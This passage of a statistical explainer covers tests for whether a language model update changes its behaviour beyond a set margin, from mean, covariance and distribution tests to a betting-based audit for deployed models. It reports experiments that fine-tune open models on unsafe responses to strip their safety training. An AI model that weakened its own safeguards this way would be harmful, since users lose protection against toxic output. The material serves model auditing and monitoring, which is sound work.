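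Dette and colleagues illustrate their test with annual curves of daily minimum temperatures from two Australian weather stations, Cape Otway (147 years of data) and Sydney (153 years). The squared length of the difference was 14.115 and V was 0.315, so at the 5% level the test rejects every margin for the squared length below 14.115 − 10.53 × 0.315 = 10.8. The square root of 10.8 is 3.3, so the data show a typical (root-mean-square) gap between the stations of at least about 3.3 degrees over the year.

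A tester can report such a bound without having chosen a margin. Quanz and Dette point out that trying every margin does not raise the false-positive rate, because a test that rejects at one margin also rejects at all smaller ones. They add that the tester can therefore choose the margin after seeing the data. Choosing it then is fine for describing the evidence, but a release decision still needs a margin fixed in advance.

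### Assumptions and simulations

Dette and colleagues prove that as the samples grow, the probability that the relevant-difference test rejects approaches 0% if the true length is below the margin, 5% if it equals the margin and 100% if it is above. They allow responses within a sample to depend on one another, as long as the process is stationary and the dependence fades quickly enough with distance. The scores also must not be too heavy-tailed, a condition that scores between 0 and 1 always meet.

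The main version of their two-sample test also assumes that the two samples are independent of each other. A team that runs both model versions on the same prompts breaks this assumption. It should instead take the paired differences and use the one-sample version, which compares the length of a single mean vector with the margin.

Self-normalisation also makes the result depend on the order of the data. If a team runs all its medical prompts first and then all its legal ones, V will partly reflect the change of topic. When the order has no meaning, the team can shuffle the prompts. Another shuffle would give a slightly different V and could change a close verdict, so the team should fix the shuffle in advance.

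The margin Δ must be greater than zero, because setting it to zero does not give a valid test of the null hypothesis of no change. If δ is zero, the middle term 2 δ·e vanishes, leaving only ‖e‖², whose distribution depends on the unknown covariances.

In simulations with 1,000 runs per setting, the false-positive rate at the boundary was generally close to 5%. Dette and colleagues also compared self-normalisation with tests that use the long-run variance, on series in which each error carried over a fixed share of the previous one. With 200 observations, the variance-based tests exceeded their nominal false-positive rate at every share tried, and by a wide margin when the share was above one half. This happened even when the researchers supplied the true long-run variance, so poor estimates cannot be the whole explanation. The self-normalised test stayed close to the nominal rate, with a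 slight excess in the hardest case (100 observations and a share of 0.8). All these simulations used smooth artificial curves. The normal approximation is less accurate for pass/fail scores with only a few flips, so the results may not apply to them.

### The extension to U-statistics

An update can change how widely scores vary without changing their average. If every answer from the old version has a toxicity score of 0.2, and three quarters of the new version's answers score 0 and the rest 0.8, both versions average 0.2. But Gini's mean difference, the average absolute gap between the scores of two randomly chosen answers, rises from 0 to 0.3. This measure is a U-statistic, an average of some function over all pairs of observations. *Strong Gaussian approximation for U-statistics in high dimensions and beyond* (Li, Cai and Hu, 2026) gives a self-normalised relevant-difference test for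 vectors of U-statistics, such as the Gini differences of ten behaviour scores.

Let G(λ) be the squared distance between the two versions' vectors of U-statistics, each calculated from the first fraction λ of its sample. Unlike D(λ), these are proper averages over the data used so far, so G(λ) estimates the full squared distance at every λ. The test statistic and its limit at the boundary are

(G(1) − Δ²) / √( average over λ of λ²[G(λ) − G(1)]² ) → B(1) / √( average over λ of [B(λ) − λB(1)]² )

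The limit lacks the factor λ² that appears in W, so the normaliser is larger and the critical value is smaller. Using 10.53 here would require the estimate to lie more than four standard errors beyond the margin.

The theory allows the number of quantities compared to grow with the sample, but more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, and a vector of 1,000 coordinates would correspond to a billion observations. This growth rate is not a cut-off for any particular sample, but a team that wants to compare embeddings using a few thousand prompts can take little reassurance from it. Unlike Dette and colleagues, Li and colleagues also require independent observations, and they acknowledge that their approach is not designed for changes in only a few of very many coordinates. Quanz and Dette's test allows more coordinates than observations, under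 further conditions on how the coordinates are correlated, but it is for a change at an unknown date.

### The choice of norm

Euclidean length is one of several norms, or measures of a vector's size. The choice of norm affects only the power of a test of the no-change null, because every norm of the change is zero exactly when all the scores are unchanged. Giessing and Fan (2023) compared a family of norms for such tests in *A bootstrap hypothesis test for high-dimensional mean vectors*. Euclidean length had the most power when many coordinates moved a little, and a norm close to the largest single change had the most power when a few moved a lot.

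Whether a change counts as relevant depends on the norm as well as the margin. The table compares four measures on ten scores, in percentage points.

| True change | Euclidean length | Largest change | Root-mean-square change | Sparsity-adjusted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten scores move 1 point | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One score moves 3.2 points, nine do not move | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
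| One score moves 3.2 points, nine move 0.1 points | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a margin of 2 points, all three changes are relevant when measured by Euclidean length, and none is relevant when measured by root-mean-square change. When measured by the largest change in any one behaviour, only the two that include a 3.2-point move are relevant. More data cannot resolve this disagreement, because the figures in the table are true values.

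The root-mean-square change is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of scores. Quanz and Dette use it so that a margin keeps its meaning when the vector is long. But unchanged scores dilute it. If a team adds 90 of them, the 3.2-point change in a single score falls from 1.0 to 0.3 on this measure. Their alternative, the sparsity-adjusted length, divides the Euclidean length by the square root of the number of scores that changed at all, so unchanged scores have no effect. But as the last row shows, nine trivial changes reduce it from 3.2 to 1.0. Their theory excludes such cases by assuming that every change is either exactly zero or large enough to detect. This assumption is hard to defend for a model update, which usually shifts almost every score slightly.

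The choice between the largest change and Euclidean length should depend on which changes would do harm. If a rise in toxicity is unacceptable however stable the other behaviours are, the team should use the largest change. Euclidean length is better when many small shifts add up to something users would notice. However, it counts overlapping scores more than once. If the same rise in toxicity raises two classifiers' scores by 2 points each, the length is 2.8 points rather than 2.

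Both measures also require scores on comparable scales, since a 1-point rise in toxicity may matter far more than a 1-point rise in refusals. One solution is to divide each net difference by the margin for that behaviour. The largest scaled change is then below 1 exactly when every behaviour is within its own margin. None of these norms distinguishes improvement from deterioration, so a large fall in toxicity also counts as drift.

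### One joint test or a test for each behaviour

A team can also test each behaviour separately against its own margin. Whether it has to correct for the number of tests depends on what it wants to show.

To certify that every behaviour is within its margin, the team runs an equivalence test at 5% for each and passes the update only if all of them succeed. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because requiring more tests to succeed cannot make a wrong pass more likely. TOST can run both of its one-sided tests at 5% for the same reason.

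Requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If ten independent tests each have 80% power, all ten succeed only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, so about nine in ten harmless updates would fail. Positive correlation between the scores raises the chance that all ten succeed, but never above 80%. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten independent tests, the team needs about 97.8% power in each. At 11% churn, a 2-point margin and no true change, that takes about 4,260 prompts instead of 2,360.

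An alarm that goes off when any one behaviour exceeds its margin needs a correction, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. If ten independent behaviours have all changed by exactly their margins, ten relevant-difference tests at 5% will raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). This is the worst case for independent tests, since changes well inside the margin rarely trigger an alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten behaviours, each test then runs at 0.5%, so the estimate must lie 2.58 standard errors beyond the margin instead of 1.645.

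The correction has a larger effect on self-normalised tests. With five behaviours, each tested at 1%, the critical value rises from 10.53 to 16.08. Dette and colleagues also suggest separate tests with a correction when testing for several changes in one series. They could not find a single critical value for all the tests, because the joint distribution of the self-normalised statistics depends on unknown quantities.

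When the prompts are independent, the tester can account for correlations between scores. Giessing and Fan simulate normally distributed noise with covariances estimated from the data, and use the 95th percentile of the largest simulated error as the half-width of an interval around each estimate. In about 95% of samples, every interval contains its true difference. The tester raises an alarm for any behaviour whose interval lies wholly beyond its margin. This method is less strict than Bonferroni when scores are strongly correlated, and it still identifies which behaviour changed.

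A joint test can't show which behaviour changed, but it has more power when a change is spread over many scores. Suppose ten independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point and a margin of 2 points, and all of them move by 3 points. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction raise at least one alarm about 45% of the time. A joint test that uses the ordinary variance estimate, with a margin of 2 points for the root-mean-square change, raises one about 92% of the time. If instead one score moves by 5 points and the others stay the same, the separate tests raise an alarm about 66% of the time and the joint test almost never does, because the root-mean-square change is only 1.6 points. A team that wants to detect both patterns can run both procedures, but it must divide the 5% error rate between them.

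## Tests for a relevant change in covariance

An update can make failures coincide more often without changing any average. Suppose a chat service has two safeguards against harmful requests. A filter should block them, and the model should refuse any that get past it. The team tests them separately and finds that each fails on 10% of harmful requests. A harmful answer reaches the user only when both fail on the same request. The table shows how often that happens when the failures are independent, and after an update to the model raises their correlation to 0.5.

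| | Both fail | Only the filter fails | Only the model fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 85.5% |

Harmful answers become more than five times as common, but each safeguard still fails on 10% of requests, so a test that compares the two failure rates with their old values will find no change.

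### Covariance and joint failures

Covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together. If each safeguard scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the product of the two scores is 1 only when both fail, so the average product is the joint failure rate. This gives

covariance = joint failure rate − (filter's failure rate × model's failure rate)

The covariance is 0 in the first row of the table and 0.055 − 0.01 = 0.045 in the second. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the correlation in the second row is 0.045/0.09 = 0.5.

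If the two failure rates stay fixed, the covariance and the joint failure rate change by the same amount, so a covariance margin of 0.01 tolerates a change of 1 percentage point in the joint failure rate. For a correlation margin, the tolerated change also depends on the two failure rates. If each safeguard failed on 1% of requests, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 would raise the joint failure rate from 0.01% to about 0.5%. This is a fiftyfold increase, although the rise in percentage points is smaller than before.

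The equivalence does not hold when the averages change. If both failure rates rise to 15% and the failures stay independent, the joint failure rate more than doubles, to 2.25%, while the covariance remains zero. With only two safeguards, it is simpler to score each request 1 if both safeguards fail and 0 otherwise, and then apply the tests for a single behaviour score.

Covariance tests are more useful when there are many pairs to check, such as the 45 pairs among ten safeguards, but they cover only pairs. If three safeguards each fail on 10% of requests and each pair fails together on 1%, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of requests. If failures were independent, this rate would be 0.1%, so it could rise tenfold without changing any covariance.

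A covariance matrix holds the variance of each score on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. For pass/fail scores, the averages determine the diagonal, because a score with mean *p* always has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Only the off-diagonal entries add information, unless the team samples several responses to each prompt.

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of refusing each harmful request, while another always refuses 90% of them and never refuses the rest. With one response per request, both have a failure rate of 10% and a variance of 0.09. With two responses per request, the covariance between the first and second failure is 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The difference matters if users retry, because ten attempts at the same request would get at least one harmful answer from the first model on 65% of requests, but from the second on only 10%.

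### A test for the largest change in covariance

Dette and Kokot (2020), in *Detecting relevant differences in the covariance operators of functional time series*, developed a relevant-difference test for data in which each observation is a curve. For curves, a covariance operator is the equivalent of a covariance matrix, with an entry for every pair of time points. Dette and Kokot measure the change by the sup-norm, the largest absolute difference between matching entries, partly because a margin for this difference is easier to interpret than a margin for an overall distance. They did not try the test on a language model's behaviour scores, so its use here is a proposal. With behaviours in place of time points, the steps are as follows.

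1. Subtract each version's average scores from its responses, and calculate a covariance matrix for each version.
2. Subtract the old matrix from the new one and find the largest absolute entry, d̂.
3. List the entries whose absolute difference is within a small cutoff of d̂, noting whether each rose or fell. This list estimates where the true maximum lies.
4. Simulate the sampling error with a bootstrap. Each response contributes to an entry the product of its two centred scores, less the average product. Multiply every response's contributions by a random number from a standard normal distribution and add them up, then record the largest simulated error among the listed entries, reversing the sign for entries that fell.
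5. Repeat the simulation many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded errors. Raise an alarm if d̂ exceeds the margin Δ by more than this percentile.

The third step matters because, in a large sample, only entries at or near the true maximum can determine d̂. Using every entry in the bootstrap would make the threshold higher than necessary and reduce the test's power, while using only the largest entry would make the threshold too low whenever several entries tied for the maximum.

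Suppose the service has a second filter, and the team tests each version of the model on a separate set of 2,000 harmful requests, with a margin of 2 points. The covariance between the model's failures and the first filter's rises from 0 to 4.5 points, and no other entry changes by more than half a point. Dette and Kokot's simulations used a cutoff of 0.1 × log(total sample size) / √(total sample size), which here is 1.3 points. Only the 4.5-point entry is on the list. Its standard error is about 0.46 points, so the threshold is 2 + 1.645 × 0.46 ≈ 2.8 points. The 4.5-point change exceeds this, so the test raises an alarm. If a second pair's covariance had risen by 4 points, both pairs would be on the list and the threshold would be about 2.9 points.

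That cutoff is in the same units as the covariances, so its effect depends on how the team scales its scores. Dette and Kokot used it on curves whose largest variance was at least 1. A pass/fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, so the same cutoff leads to more entries being listed than it would on their scale, which makes the test more cautious.

The theory for curves also covers covariance matrices if the number of scores is fixed, because joining a response's scores with straight lines turns them into a curve. Between the original scores, the covariance of these curves is a weighted average of the matrix entries, so the largest difference in covariance always occurs at a pair of original scores.

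This test assumes independent samples, as the two-sample test for means does. If both versions of the model answer the same prompts, a natural adaptation is to multiply the old and new contributions from each prompt by the same random number, so that the bootstrap reproduces the correlation between them. Dette and Kokot's theorems do not cover this paired version.

As with the test for means, the false-positive rate at the margin approaches 5% in large samples. In Dette and Kokot's simulations with 100 curves per sample, this rate was 3.9% for independent, normally distributed data, 3.1% for heavier-tailed data, and 5.7% and 4.2% in two settings where successive curves were correlated.

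Their power figures come from a version of the test that detects a change at an unknown date within one series. The table shows how often it raised an alarm when the change came halfway through the series and the data were independent. The last column gives the rate for an earlier test that measures the overall size of the change instead of its maximum.

| True maximum change, as a multiple of the margin | 100 curves | 200 curves | 200 curves, overall size |
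|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 1.3 | 21.5% | 33.6% | 25.4% |
| 1.6 | 47.0% | 74.9% | 51.2% |
| 1.9 | 73.0% | 96.0% | 70.6% |

Even with 200 curves, the true change had to exceed the margin by about 60% before the test detected it three times in four. The simulation multiplied every curve after the change by the same factor, so the comparison may not hold for changes confined to a few entries.

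Dette and Kokot also compared the egg-laying patterns of 256 shorter-lived and 278 longer-lived fruit flies, recording each day's eggs as a share of the fly's lifetime total. A test for exactly equal covariances rejected equality at the 5% level. At the same level, the relevant-difference test rejected with a margin of 0.0001 but not with 0.0002. Dette and Kokot questioned whether the difference mattered in practice. A variance of 0.0001 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1% of a fly's lifetime eggs.

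### Changes in the direction of variation

A covariance matrix also defines directions of variation. The first direction is the weighted combination of scores that varies most between responses, and each later one varies most among the directions at right angles to those before it. These directions are called eigenvectors for a matrix and eigenfunctions for curves, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue.

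Suppose toxicity has a variance of 4 in the old version's responses, sycophancy has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The leading direction is then toxicity alone. If an update rotates this direction by 30 degrees towards sycophancy, the variances become 3.25 and 1.75, and the correlation becomes 0.54. The averages and eigenvalues can stay the same, but unusually toxic responses now also tend to be unusually sycophantic. The developers might then look for a kind of prompt that has begun to trigger both.

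Aue, Dette and Rice (2019), in *Two-sample tests for relevant differences in the eigenfunctions of covariance operators*, set a margin for such rotations. They scale each direction to length 1 and measure the squared distance between the old and new directions, which is 2 − 2 cos θ for an angle θ. They reverse one direction if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, because a direction and its opposite describe the same variation. Their margin of 0.1 corresponds to a rotation of about 18 degrees, and the 30-degree rotation gives a squared distance of 0.27.

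The sampling error of a direction depends on how clearly its eigenvalue stands apart from the others. For two normally distributed scores with eigenvalues τ₁ and τ₂ and *n* independent responses, the standard error of the angle, in radians, is approximately

√(τ₁τ₂) / [(τ₁ − τ₂) × √n]

With 1,000 responses, this error is about 1.2 degrees when the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, but 13.6 degrees when they are 4 and 3.5. In general, the error depends on all the eigenvalues and directions, so Aue and colleagues avoid estimating it by using self-normalisation.

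The test for directions requires distinct eigenvalues because the directions are not defined when two are equal. The two safeguards at the start break this condition when their failures are independent and equally common, since every combination then has the same variance and there is no leading direction. If the correlation instead rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the leading direction would stay the same, with equal weight on both failures, but its eigenvalue would rise from 0.099 to 0.135. Aue and colleagues also derived a relevant-difference test for eigenvalues, but found it generally less powerful than the one for directions.

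In their simulations with 50 or 100 correlated curves per sample, the test for directions had a false-positive rate close to the intended 5% at the margin, but its power was modest. With 100 curves per sample, it detected a relevant change in only 75% of runs when the two samples' leading directions were at right angles, a squared distance of 2 against a margin of 0.1. When they tested four directions together with a Bonferroni correction, the detection rate fell to 56%.

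They also applied the test to the yearly temperature curves of six Australian weather stations. At five stations, years differed mainly in being warmer or cooler throughout. At the sixth, Gayndah, most of the variation came in winter. With a margin of 0.1, Gayndah's leading direction differed from that of every other station at the 5% level. But only two of these five differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs of stations.

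### Embeddings with thousands of dimensions

A covariance matrix for *p* scores has *p*(*p* + 1)/2 distinct entries, so ten scores give 55 entries and an embedding with 1,000 coordinates gives 500,500. Many covariance tests can handle data with more coordinates than observations, but their usual null hypothesis is that the two matrices are exactly equal. Some use the largest difference between corresponding entries, while others add up the squared differences.

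Even without a margin, the false-positive rate is hard to control. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, simulated five tests at a nominal rate of 5%. A 2007 test by Schott, which adds up squared differences and assumes normal data, gave false positives in up to 43% of runs when the data were not normal, and up to 11% when they were. A later test by Li and Chen, which does not assume normal data, reached about 13%. A test based on the largest difference gave too few false positives, with a rate as low as 0.00% in some settings, so it would also miss real changes.

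The tests by Schott and by Li and Chen take their thresholds from the normal distribution, which does not fit the sum of squares when the coordinates are strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues instead use a skewed distribution matched to the data, and their test's false-positive rate stayed between 3.6% and 6.6%.

A well-calibrated test of exact equality can still reject because of a difference too small to matter. In *Simultaneous test of the mean vectors and covariance matrices for high-dimensional data*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2024) test whether both the averages and the covariances are equal. With samples of about 200 and 280 observations, each with 320 coordinates, their test rejected equality in 95% of runs when every variance in one sample was 10% larger. A developer might consider that change harmless. The test also requires fewer coordinates than total observations across the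 two samples, so it could not compare 1,000-coordinate embeddings from two sets of 300 responses.

Some techniques for improving these tests do not work once there is a margin. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Covariance Testing with Null-Preserving Transformations* (Shu and Zhu, 2026) applies the same reversible linear transformation to both samples before comparing them. Equal covariance matrices stay equal, which preserves the no-change null, and a suitable transformation can improve both the false-positive rate and power. But the transformation can also change the size of any difference. Doubling every score, for example, quadruples every covariance, so the same margin would represent a different tolerance.

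Adding a margin to the null hypothesis does not solve the shortage of data either. With 200 responses from each version and 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, each entry of the difference between the two sample covariance matrices has a standard error of about 0.1. There are about half a million distinct entries, so the largest difference between two identical versions would typically be around 0.5.

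Dette and Kokot's test would probably raise a false alarm here if the margin were 0.2. The bootstrap would use only the few entries near the maximum, so the threshold would be roughly 0.4. Their theory avoids this problem because it concerns smooth curves, whose neighbouring points have similar covariances and so do not each add a separate chance of a large error. Embedding coordinates have no such order.

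The directions of variation are no more reliable. The 200 responses can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 801 of the 1,000 will appear to have no variance. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the largest estimated eigenvalue will be about (1 + √(1,000/200))² ≈ 10.5, by a standard result in random matrix theory. Two samples from the same model would therefore each seem to have a strong leading direction, and these directions would be almost at right angles to each other.

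Theoretical guarantees for these tests can require very large samples. One of the theorems that support Shu and Zhu's test applies only if the number of distinct matrix entries is small relative to the size of the smaller sample. With 1,000 coordinates, that sample would need far more than 500,000 responses if the theorem's constant is of ordinary size. Shu and Zhu's example compares 304 genes in two types of breast tumour, which gives 46,360 distinct entries, but the smaller group has only 141 tumours. The test may still be accurate in that example, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

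### Fixing a few directions in advance

A team can avoid most of these problems by choosing a few directions before the comparison and measuring each embedding only along them. Five directions give a covariance matrix with 15 distinct entries, few enough for Dette and Kokot's test. One candidate is the direction from the average embedding of compliant answers to that of refusals. The variance along it shows how sharply the model separates the two, so a margin for it has some behavioural meaning. The team could also use the directions along which the old version's responses vary most.

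The directions must come from data other than the responses being tested, such as earlier responses or responses to prompts set aside for this purpose. If the team picks the directions along which the two versions differ most and then tests the same responses, it selects for noise and will get too many false alarms. Both versions also need the same embedding model and the same directions for the numbers to be comparable.

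Covariances remain hard to estimate even after the dimension is reduced. Suppose the team compares the variance along a single direction, with normally distributed values, independent samples and a margin of 20% of the old variance. With 200 responses per version, the new variance would have to be about 69% larger than the old one for the test to have 80% power. With 2,000 responses per version, an increase of about 33% would be enough.

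The test cannot detect a change outside the directions fixed in advance. If an update adds variation in a random direction of a 1,000-coordinate embedding, on average only 0.5% of that variation will fall within any five chosen directions. The method therefore suits changes the team already has reason to expect, such as a less distinct boundary between refusing and complying. To look for unexpected changes, a team needs either far more responses or a measure that compares whole distributions without estimating every covariance, such as a kernel distance.

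## Tests with a tolerance for the whole distribution

Two versions of a model can have the same average score and the same variance, yet differ in how often they give a very bad answer. Suppose half of the old version's answers have a toxicity score of 0 and the other half score 0.4. After an update, 90% of answers score about 0.13 and the other 10% score 0.8. Both versions have an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, so tests of means and variances would miss the new, highly toxic answers.

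Comparing whole distributions is useful when the team does not know where in the distribution a change will appear. The team then has to choose a distance between distributions and a margin (or tolerance) for that distance. If it already knows that scores above 0.7 are the problem, it can count them and use the tests for a single pass/fail score instead.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a widely used distance of this kind. It relies on a kernel, a function that rates how similar two scores are. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2h²), equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *h* controls how fast it falls. If X and X′ are two random scores from the old version, and Y and Y′ two from the new one, then

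MMD² = average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y)

MMD compares the average similarity of scores within each version with the average similarity across versions. If the versions have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are the same. In the toxicity example, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives averages of 0.57 and 0.82 within the two versions and 0.55 across them, for an MMD of about 0.53. For text, the kernel can compare embeddings instead of scores.

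The MMD has an equivalent definition that explains its name, maximum mean discrepancy. Each function in a certain set of smooth functions is applied to both versions' scores, and the MMD is the largest resulting difference between the two averages. A test designed for language models uses another distance, which replaces the smooth functions with small neural networks.

### A bet that the model has changed

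Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, had two users in mind. One is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model and wants to hear only about drastic side effects. The other is a regulator that has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only by sending it prompts. Their neural-net distance is

D = largest value, over all networks φ, of [average φ(old score) − average φ(new score)]

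Each network φ turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number between −q and q, where q is below 1/2. The null hypothesis is D ≤ ε and the alternative is D > ε, so this is a relevant-difference test with the tolerance ε as its margin.

The test measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary bettor who wagers that the model has changed by more than ε.

1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Both versions answer a new prompt, and a scoring function rates the old version's answer *b* and the new version's answer *b′*.
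3. A network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, gives the betting score S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε). The test multiplies the bettor's wealth by S.
4. If wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-positive rate of 5%, the test rejects the null and stops. Otherwise it retrains φ on all the scores so far, to make the average of log[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] as large as possible, and moves to the next prompt.

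Under the null, the bettor cannot expect to profit. The earlier prompts have already determined φ, so the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) on the next prompt is at most D, which is at most ε. Since 1 + ε never exceeds exp(ε),

average S ≤ (1 + ε) / exp(ε) ≤ 1

The bettor's average wealth therefore never rises above 1. Statisticians call a non-negative process with this property an e-process. By Ville's inequality (1939), such a process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Otherwise, a bettor who stopped on reaching 20 would have an average wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible.

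This limit covers the whole sequence of prompts, so the team can check after every prompt and decide whether to continue. Repeating an ordinary 5% test as data arrive adds a new chance of a false alarm each time. Richter and colleagues compared their betting test with a repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for equal distributions, on three unchanged models. The repeated test raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the models, and the betting test in 1 of 24 for one model. These counts are too small to show which test raises fewer false alarms, so the reason to prefer the betting test is its proven limit on them.

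### How the tolerance slows the test

The time to an alarm depends on how fast the logarithm of wealth grows. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with an average growth of 0.010 per prompt, the test takes about 300 prompts to reach it. Dividing by exp(ε) subtracts ε from the growth on every prompt. A tolerance of 0.0038 therefore reduces the average growth to 0.0062, and the test needs about 480 prompts. A tolerance of 0.010 reduces the average growth to zero.

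The growth rate can be much smaller than the distance D. Take again the update that answers 42 in 1,000 requests that the old version refused, and refuses 30 that it answered. With q close to 1/2, D is about 0.012, three times a tolerance of 0.0038. But the bettor loses money on the 30 requests that went the other way, so the best strategy is to stake only a sixth of current wealth on each prompt. The average growth, before subtracting the tolerance, is then

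0.042 × log(1 + 1/6) + 0.030 × log(1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.0010

With no tolerance, the test would take about 3,000 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, log wealth falls by 0.0028 per prompt on average, so the test will probably never raise an alarm, even though the change exceeds the tolerance.

Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance, provided the network learns to make wealth grow whenever D exceeds ε. A bettor can meet this condition when ε is zero by making the stakes small enough. But when ε is positive, smaller stakes do not reduce the charge of ε per prompt, and no network can meet the condition for changes like this one.

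Multiplying the tolerance ε by the stake λ before subtracting it would solve the problem. Each betting score becomes 1 + λ[φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε]. Its average under the null is still at most 1, and a small enough λ makes wealth grow whenever D exceeds ε. In the refusal example, this version would need about 6,400 prompts.

### Experiments on toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with no tolerance on three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe responses to remove its safety training, and saved 10 checkpoints along the way. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of the answers. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered Llama 3 checkpoints in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered ones. When both sets of answers came from the same model with different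 random seeds, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

They then tested tolerances using Llama 3 alone. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation or turning code into text, and average toxicity rose. The smallest tolerance, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including a higher temperature (more random word choice). The largest, 0.076, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and a version that other fine-tuning had made less likely to refuse. With 4,000 prompts per run, the test detected a change in all five models in every run at low tolerances. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each model's estimated distance from the original, and at high tolerances the test consistently detected no change.

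For one of the five models, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm at two tolerances that were supposedly large enough to cover the change. Chance could explain this, because a test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce 3 or more alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. (Richter and colleagues give 8.6%, which is the probability of exactly 3.) The alarms may also have been correct, because the true distance was probably larger than the estimate. The estimate comes from a trained network, which may not be the best one possible, and from a geometric mean of betting scores, which is lower than an ordinary mean.

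Because of the geometric mean, these estimates also measure the growth rate of wealth more closely than they measure D. That would explain why detection in the experiments faded near the estimated distance, even though the test can miss changes well beyond a tolerance stated in terms of D.

In the translation audit, the tolerance was 0.0072, the estimated distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with examples in the prompt. The examples raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, averaged 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts.

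### What the guarantee requires of the prompts

D is an average over all prompts, so the guarantee requires each new prompt to be a random draw from the same pool. Suppose the tolerance is 0.005 and an update changes only the answers to medical prompts, which make up half the pool, by a distance of 0.010. The overall distance is 0.005, which is within the tolerance. But if all the medical prompts come first, the distance is 0.010 throughout the first half, and the bettor's wealth can grow. Shuffling the prompts prevents this. With a tolerance of zero, the order matters less, because no order gives the bettor an advantage if the two versions respond identically to every prompt. Whether or not the tolerance is zero, neither version may change during the audit.

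An audit that ends without an alarm does not show that the model stayed within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues repeated the translation audit with larger models. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.079 with a simple prompt and 0.121 with examples, which gave a tolerance of 0.0604. They then compared the simply prompted model with Aya-23-35B, whose average of 0.123 was more than 50% higher. The test found no difference in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts, but it may have needed more prompts. To reach a wealth of 20 in 600 prompts, log wealth would have had to grow by more than 0.065 per prompt on average before subtracting the tolerance.

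### Kernel tests of equivalence

To certify that two distributions are close, a team has to reverse the hypotheses. Liu and Gandy (2026) do this for MMD in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Their null hypothesis is that the true MMD is at least the margin θ. They estimate the MMD by replacing the three averages in its formula with averages over the observed scores, and give two ways to decide whether the estimate is small enough to reject the null hypothesis.

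One test uses a normal approximation and declares equivalence when the estimated MMD² is at least 1.645 standard errors below the squared margin θ². As with the test for mean vectors, the normally distributed part of the error disappears as the true distance approaches zero, so the approximation fails when the margin is small.

The other way relies on the triangle inequality:

true MMD ≤ observed MMD + error of the old sample + error of the new sample

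Each error is the MMD between a sample and the distribution it came from. The tester resamples the scores many times to estimate η, the 95th percentile of the two errors' sum, and declares equivalence if the observed MMD plus η is below θ. If the true MMD is θ or more, the tester can wrongly declare equivalence only when the errors add up to more than η, which happens at most about 5% of the time in large samples. The test is cautious because it allows for both errors lowering the observed MMD by their full amount, which rarely happens. It assumes independent samples, so each version needs its own prompts.

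The margin has to be fairly large for an unchanged model to pass. If half of all answers score 0 and half score 0.4, as in the old version above, and the team has 1,000 scores from each version, the bootstrap test needs a margin of about 0.10 to pass an unchanged model 80% of the time. An MMD of that size corresponds to a shift of about 8 percentage points in the share of answers that score 0.4. An unpaired TOST on this share alone would need a margin of 6.5 points, so testing the whole distribution requires only a modestly larger margin in this case.

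Liu and Gandy tested their methods on simulated data and images of handwritten digits, but not on language models. In simulations with two normal distributions whose averages differed, too many pairs that differed by the full margin passed as equivalent under the normal approximation, especially when the margin was small. The bootstrap kept this error rate under control but had less power. They then compared images of the digit 1 with sets in which a growing share of the images showed a 3. Sets again passed too often under the normal approximation. The bootstrap was well calibrated, and sets with no 3s almost always passed under it.

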